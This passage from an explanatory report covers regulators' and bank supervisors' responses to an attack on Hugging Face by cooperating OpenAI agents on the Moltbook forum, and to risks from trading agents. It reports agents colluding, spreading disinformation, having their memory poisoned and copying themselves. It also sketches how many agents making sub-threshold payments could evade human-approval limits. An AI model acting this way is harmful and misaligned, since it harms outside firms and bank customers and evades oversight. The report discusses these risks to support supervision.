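The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is formal and covers more companies. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* reports that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The attack may still have made the investigation more urgent.

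OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and answers from developers of general-purpose models. Under the Act's timetable, this power took effect on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack. Such a demand does not imply a breach. It is unclear whether the Commission has made one about the attack.

OpenAI launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face, ran the test and owned the computers on which the agents built their message board. Hawley's Senate inquiry is therefore an ordinary case of questioning the company in charge, and it gives less support than it first appears to the argument that scrutiny may reach the businesses around a network.

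OpenAI is one of the businesses around Moltbook. In February 2026 it hired Peter Steinberger, whose OpenClaw software most Moltbook agents use, to work on personal agents that will interact with one another. In March it announced that it was buying Promptfoo, a company that tests agents for risky behaviour. Reports of the American inquiries do not suggest that the inquiries concern these ties.

A regulator investigating events on Moltbook would have good reason to approach the developers of the commercial models that agents use. Each time an agent calls one of these models, its software sends the context window to the developer's servers. The context window may include posts the agent has just read, and the model's reply contains the agent's next action. A developer that kept these records could compare what agents read with what they did next, which researchers could not do from public posts.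 The records would also contain owners' private messages, so a request would have to be narrow, and the developer may already have deleted the records.

### Banks and their supervisors

Financial supervisors have paid more attention to agents acting together than other officials have. They worry mainly about trading agents that react alike, and about attacks or failures that reach many banks at once through shared technology. Almost all their actions in 2026 were information requests and warnings.

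| Date in 2026 | Authority | Subject | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Bank of England | Simulations of agents that trade alike | Warning |
| June | US bank supervisors | Vendors, client data and ways to switch AI off | Information request |
| 10 June | Financial Stability Board | Draft advice on AI, including agents that collude | Warning |
| 30 June | Bank of England | Possible need for a market-wide emergency stop | Warning |
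| July | European Central Bank | Plans against AI-enabled cyberattacks, due by the end of October | Information request |
| 31 August | Chair of the Financial Stability Board | Disruption at many firms at once | Warning |
| October | US bank supervisors | Limits on agents, records of their decisions and shutdown | Information request |
| 15 October | Financial Stability Board | Final advice, with more on agents | Warning |
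| November | Bank of England | Agents that interact across institutions | Warning |

The October questions came from three American supervisors: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, relies on unnamed sources. The supervisors asked what stops an agent from exceeding its authority, whether people still take part in key decisions, and whether a bank can trace what an agent did and shut it down. They had not yet told banks what to do.

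These questions mostly predate the Hugging Face attack. In April the Comptroller's office announced that the three agencies would issue a formal request for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. In June, supervisors were already asking banks about outside suppliers and "kill switches" during routine examinations, according to The Standard's *U.S. bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The attack was one of several incidents that had intensified the debate by October.

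The European Central Bank's letter on defending against and recovering from cyberattacks comes closest to a formal action, because it set a deadline for banks to produce plans. Supervisors also asked euro-zone banks to map the AI they and their suppliers use and to make sure they can switch systems off and restart them safely. British authorities encouraged the largest banks to consider recovery systems entirely separate from their main computers, but planned no new requirements.

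An unnamed senior executive at a large European bank told Reuters of fears that AI could do major damage to banks and markets within six months. The Reuters report gives no estimate of how likely this is.

**The Financial Stability Board**

The Financial Stability Board coordinates national financial authorities, and its advice is not binding. Its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives more attention to interaction between agents than most official documents do. It warns that agents may collude in cyberattacks or spread disinformation to reach their goals, and that several agents together may behave in unforeseen ways even without colluding. It also warns that malicious data planted in an agent's memory could influence it over time. Separately, it notes that banks relying on the same models may act alike and make a market crisis worse.

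The board published the draft a month before the attack and strengthened the final version in October. Its stated reasons, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, were comments on the draft, banks' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks agents carry. The attack was not among them. The final version advises firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval.

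Such triggers may miss harm that no single agent causes. Suppose a bank requires approval for any payment over $10,000, and 1,000 agents each send $9,000 to the same fraudulent address. Together they send $9 million, and none of the payments requires approval. The bank would also need a limit on what all its agents together can send to one recipient. If the agents belonged to different banks, even this limit might fail unless the banks shared information.

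**The Bank of England's study of an emergency stop**

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed the risks agents bring to payments, markets and cybersecurity in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech at a European Central Bank conference on 30 June. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that the Bank is considering whether markets need a control that would limit or halt trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. The Bank is also testing simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to see which features of agents' design make them trade alike. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank had begun such work by April, when it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that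 it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

Stock exchanges already use circuit breakers. In the United States, a 7% fall in the main share index normally pauses trading for 15 minutes. Such a pause could interrupt a spiral of automatic selling and give people time to look for the fault. If they did not find it, the agents might start selling again when the market reopened.

A bank's off switch stops only that bank's agents. If many banks set their switches to close positions when losses reach the same level, the switches could set off a wave of selling, as automatic safety rules did in Kohli's simulation. Stopping agents from trading would not prevent manipulation from spreading through messages, because the agents could still read and write them.

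In September, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey supported introducing an AI kill switch without waiting for new rules, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026). A month earlier, as chair of the Financial Stability Board, he had warned in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) about the risks of the most advanced AI. He called the cyber risk the "most immediate concern" and urged firms to prepare for disruption at many companies at once, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026). One stolen password or faulty supplier could cause such disruption without any contact between agents.

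The Bank's November warnings were more relevant to agent networks. Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, said that trading agents could collude and make it harder for investors to find buyers, as reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). The committee also examined what might happen when agents at different institutions interact or respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). These warnings are about a possible future, as Breeden said in June that firms were using autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk tasks such as research.

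**Customers' agents**

Most of this scrutiny concerns agents that banks themselves use. The argument about adjacent businesses holds only if supervisors also care about agents that belong to banks' customers, such as one that reads a false post on a forum and sends away its owner's savings. The customer's bank may see only a payment made with the right password. Breeden did mention that agents might make purchases for consumers, and questioned whether existing rules would be sufficient. The questions that American supervisors reportedly asked in October do not cover customers' agents.

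### The case against scrutiny of adjacent businesses

Critics can object that questioning the firms around a network often misses the source of the failure. Questioning a bank or model developer would not have led anyone to correct Moltbook's database settings, and Meta did not own the site at the time. A regulator that pursues the company with the most money may also leave the riskiest networks alone, especially forums with no corporate owner.

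The case for scrutinizing a firm depends on what that firm can change. As Moltbook's owner, Meta controls the instruction file that agents fetch, so officials would have good reason to ask it about that file. The makers of OpenClaw choose its default settings, which could include a sandbox like the one that stopped the self-copying attack in tests. A bank can delay a suspicious payment. Meta's advertising business, by contrast, has no known role in what agents read on Moltbook, so an inquiry there would reveal little about the forum.

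Others think detailed rules would be premature. In its comments on the Financial Stability Board's draft, GFMA (2026), an association of financial-market firms, asked for guidance based on broad principles rather than detailed prescriptions. The draft illustrates the danger of giving specific advice too early, because it told firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and the board withdrew that advice four months later. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the final version says that agents do not reason like humans and that their behaviour can change when they receive new tools or prompts. The law firm Orrick (2026) points out that the board also did not design its draft to address the risks of the most advanced models.

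None of the studies of manipulation on Moltbook documented a loss outside the site, which supports some caution about new rules. A rule that made Meta or a bank pay for such losses would address a kind of harm that nobody has yet measured. In January, the British MPs who criticised the Bank of England argued against waiting, which they said exposed the public to "potential serious harm". The July attack showed that cooperating agents could harm an outside company within days, though those agents belonged to one developer and had an unusually strong reason to work together.

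Information requests can supply the missing evidence before anyone writes a rule, so the objection that scrutiny is premature applies much less to them. They still take firms time to answer, and smaller banks have had to answer them too, but a useful request could be short. A supervisor could ask ten large banks how many payments customers' agents had made, how many of those the customers disputed, and whether any disputed payments went to the same recipient. If the banks could not identify payments made by agents, the supervisor would learn that they need a way to do so.
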